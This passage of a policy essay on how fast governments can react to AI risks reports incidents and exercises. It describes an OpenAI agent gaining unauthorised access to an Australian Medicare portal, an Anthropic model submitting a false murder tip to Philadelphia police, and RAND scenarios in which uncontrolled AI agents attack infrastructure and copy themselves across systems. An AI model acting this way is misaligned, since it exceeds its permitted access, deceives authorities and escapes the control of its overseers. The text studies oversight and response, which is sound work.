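Other evidence suggests the pace could increase. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites METR's estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it has historically, and that anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would be unsurprising. All the forecasters on the team now think AI able to replace a company's human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. That is sooner than Daniel Kokotajlo's August estimate of an even chance before 2029. If the team is right, a law that is 24 months away will come about a year too late to govern the change.

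### How long people took to react in 2026

On 19 June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed.

| What happened | Date | Days since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI had recorded the breach internally | By 12 August | Up to 54 |
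| OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible | 10 September | 29 |
| The agency confirmed the flaw | 15 September | 5 |
| The prime minister's office learned of it | 19 September | 4 |

The whole process took 92 days. OpenAI discovered the breach only when it reviewed billions of training and testing runs. It emailed an address for public tips, and the agency's security staff read the email almost 36 hours later. The Australian prime minister complained that disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). The government plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

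OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, so the delay probably did little damage. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the unauthorised access and for how it handled the response.

In another case, an Anthropic model submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website on 18 July. Anthropic told the police 81 days later, on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The police had not known about the tip, which the website's records showed as spam and nobody had forwarded to them, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

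American states have begun to set deadlines for such reports. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives large developers 15 days to report critical safety incidents, and from January 2027 New York's RAISE Act will give them 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). If these deadlines had applied to the Medicare breach and run from 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report it by 27 August under the 15-day rule and by 15 August under the 72-hour rule. It sent its email 14 days after the first date and 26 days after the second.

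A reporting deadline cannot shorten the time before the developer notices an incident, which was the longest delay in the Medicare case. These incidents may also have been too minor to count as critical under either law, and the states' rules do not require a developer to warn a foreign agency. To detect incidents sooner, developers would have to monitor their agents in real time instead of searching the records afterwards.

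The two cases probably make detection look better than it is, since both are incidents that somebody eventually found. But they are weak evidence of how quickly people would react to a disaster, because a company or agency would presumably respond faster to an attack that was killing people than to an email about a flaw in a statistics website.

### Rehearsing a crisis

RAND has studied how officials might react to such an attack in its Day After AGI exercises. In each two-hour exercise, 10 to 16 people play the senior officials who advise the American president on national security, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser. The players get a briefing on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future and discuss what to recommend. An expert then tells them how the crisis has developed, usually for the worse, and they discuss it again. Note-takers record what the players disagree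 about and what they wish they had.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes one scenario played by four groups in 2025. The groups had 50 players in all, 17 of them current or former government officials. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and are spreading through computer systems worldwide.

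The players' recommendations depended on whom they blamed. They wanted to mobilise forces to stop China from moving against Taiwan if China had attacked, but wanted China's help to lock down networks if AI agents had acted alone. A government could hardly do both, and choosing wrongly would lose time it might not be able to make up. The players therefore wanted a way to trace an attack quickly. They also looked for responses that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised.

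The players found few tools for the second week. They doubted that the government could shut down specific systems or even knew which ones were most at risk. Many thought an effective response might be almost impossible once the agents had spread so widely. The players wanted a detailed response plan and backup systems for critical infrastructure to be ready before the crisis.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports six runs of a scenario in which China starts a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months and an American company then announces that it already has AGI. The players' advice depended on how much time they thought was left. Those who believed that the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured aggressive steps, which would have cut short the government's normal procedures.

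For *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (2026), Shenk, Chessen and colleagues ran ten exercises with 119 participants about a pandemic caused by the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. The participants' highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning, which would reduce the time needed to detect an outbreak.

Rich Girven of RAND reports 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, with more than 1,400 player hours, and says the aim is preparedness, not prediction. The exercises can show which facts officials will ask for, which choices conflict and which plans are missing, such as one for shutting down compromised robots. They can't establish how likely a scenario is or whether a recommended measure would work, because RAND wrote the scenarios and decided how events unfolded. RAND also changed details between runs, so the groups' answers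 are not strictly comparable, though finding a missing plan doesn't require a controlled experiment.

Smith and colleagues expect the American government's policy on AGI to develop more through crises and specific incidents that demand a response than through policymaking in advance. This is plausible, given that Australia's Medicare breach strengthened the Australian government's case for a new law. But a country can learn from a crisis only if it can still change course afterwards, and the first serious AI crisis may not be mild.

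Mengesha similarly argues that learning from AI emergencies could be too dangerous or too slow, because harms may become more severe while response times get shorter. The organisations that respond to nuclear accidents and epidemics built up trust and common procedures over decades, partly by learning from emergencies. Mengesha suggests copying the results of that experience, such as the international health rules that oblige countries to report certain signals within a fixed time, even if they are not yet sure what the signals mean.

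### When nobody knows where disaster starts

Rivals may fail to act in time even if they all see the danger. In experiments by the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg, which Mengesha cites, cooperation collapsed when players did not know how much money would avert a shared disaster.

Cooperation can fail in this way even if every player is sure what the others will do. Suppose ten countries can each contribute to a fund, and each loses 30 if the fund is too small. If they know the fund needs exactly 100, they can give 10 each. A country that gives 9 instead saves 1 but loses 30, so it has good reason to give the full 10.

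Now suppose the amount needed could be anything from 50 to 150, with equal chances. Holding back one unit raises the chance of disaster by one percentage point. This costs the country 0.01 × 30 = 0.3 on average and saves it 1, so it keeps the money, even though contributing the unit would have saved the ten countries an average of 3 in total. If they all reason this way, the fund stays empty and the disaster is certain. In this example, the countries have reason to contribute again once research narrows the range to less than 30 units.

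AI developers are in a similar position, because nobody knows how capable a system has to be before people can no longer control it. Each company may judge that one more step adds little danger and brings it a large benefit. Governments could agree on a fixed limit well below the levels they fear. They would also need to penalize companies for crossing it, since crossing it might not cause a disaster. The experiments had no inspectors or courts, so they don't show that governments would fail to enforce such a limit.

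### Gaining time to react

Governments can decide and act faster if they prepare early. The RAND players wanted shutdown switches built into robots and infrastructure, and agreements with the companies that operate them. These measures take years, so a government has to start before it knows whether it will need them.

An automatic trigger removes most of the delay caused by deciding what to do. For example, a data centre could disconnect itself when its monitors detect an AI agent copying itself to outside systems. This would suit sudden harm, where a meeting could use up all the time available to respond. But false alarms could interrupt hospitals or banks, and an attacker might set off the trigger deliberately. In two of the RAND exercises, players discussing whether to build shutdown switches into many products raised concerns about security and civil rights.

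Kolt and colleagues examined rules and frameworks from the United States, China and the European Union. They found ways to change them, but no statement of what information should prompt a change. They have reservations about precise triggers, however, and think open-ended standards may be better because detailed rules cannot anticipate every case. That is reasonable for gradual harm, but in an emergency, officials applying an open-ended standard still have to argue about whether to act.

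For harms that spread through connected systems, Kolt and colleagues recommend acting early and on a large scale, before the evidence is complete. They compare this to closing borders in an epidemic, which works much better before the disease has spread. The case for strong action can therefore weaken even as the evidence improves. They also expect that some oversight will have to be automated, because human reviewers could not keep up with failures in thousands of places at once.

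The argument depends on how losses grow. Suppose an operator gets a warning about a fault, and stopping the system would cause a loss of 5. If the fault is real, it has caused a loss of 1 so far, and the operator will have to stop the system eventually. A full investigation takes ten days.

- If the damage doubles every day, it reaches 1,024 by the end of the investigation. Stopping at once is better on average if the chance that the warning is right is above about 0.5%.
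- If the damage grows by 1 a day, it reaches only 11. Stopping at once is then better only if that chance is above one in three.

The operator therefore has to know how the damage grows, and a wrong guess either wastes money on false alarms or allows a disaster.

Slowing development gives legislators more time to react. If horizons doubled every 12 months, they would be 4 times longer by the time a law that took 24 months was finished, instead of about 100 times longer at the present pace. To finish before horizons grew more than 4 times at the present pace, legislators would have just over seven months.

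If a mistake could be permanent, planners can choose not to rely on reacting at all. Under the precautionary principle, which governments use in environmental and health policy, regulators can act before they have proof of harm, and they often require a developer to show first that its product is safe. Critics object that this gives up too many benefits of new technology. Their objection is strong when people can repair the harm, but much weaker when they can't. Officials still have to decide which dangers are plausible enough to justify such a rule, as the town had to decide whether to plan for the collapse of an ice sheet.

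### When waiting is irreversible too

The town with the salt marsh could safely wait for news, because nobody else could build on the marsh in the meantime. A country that delays advanced AI may give a rival time to gain a permanent advantage. If it goes ahead, it may build a system that nobody can control. In RAND's Two Moonshots exercises, the players most worried about China wanted to speed up American progress or counter China's, while those most worried about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China.

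People who favor going ahead and people who favor waiting can both appeal to precaution, each citing the danger they fear more, so the principle does not settle which a government should do. Suppose a government estimates a 5% chance of permanent harm if it goes ahead and the same chance if it waits while its rival continues. An agreement that both will wait could reduce both risks, which would make it better than either choice alone.

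Such an agreement must also meet the reaction-time condition. Inspectors must detect cheating, and governments must respond, before the cheater gains an irreversible advantage. Tom Davidson's figures, which he used to criticise Plan A, imply that by 2033 an intelligence explosion could take about two weeks, so monthly inspection reports could come too late.
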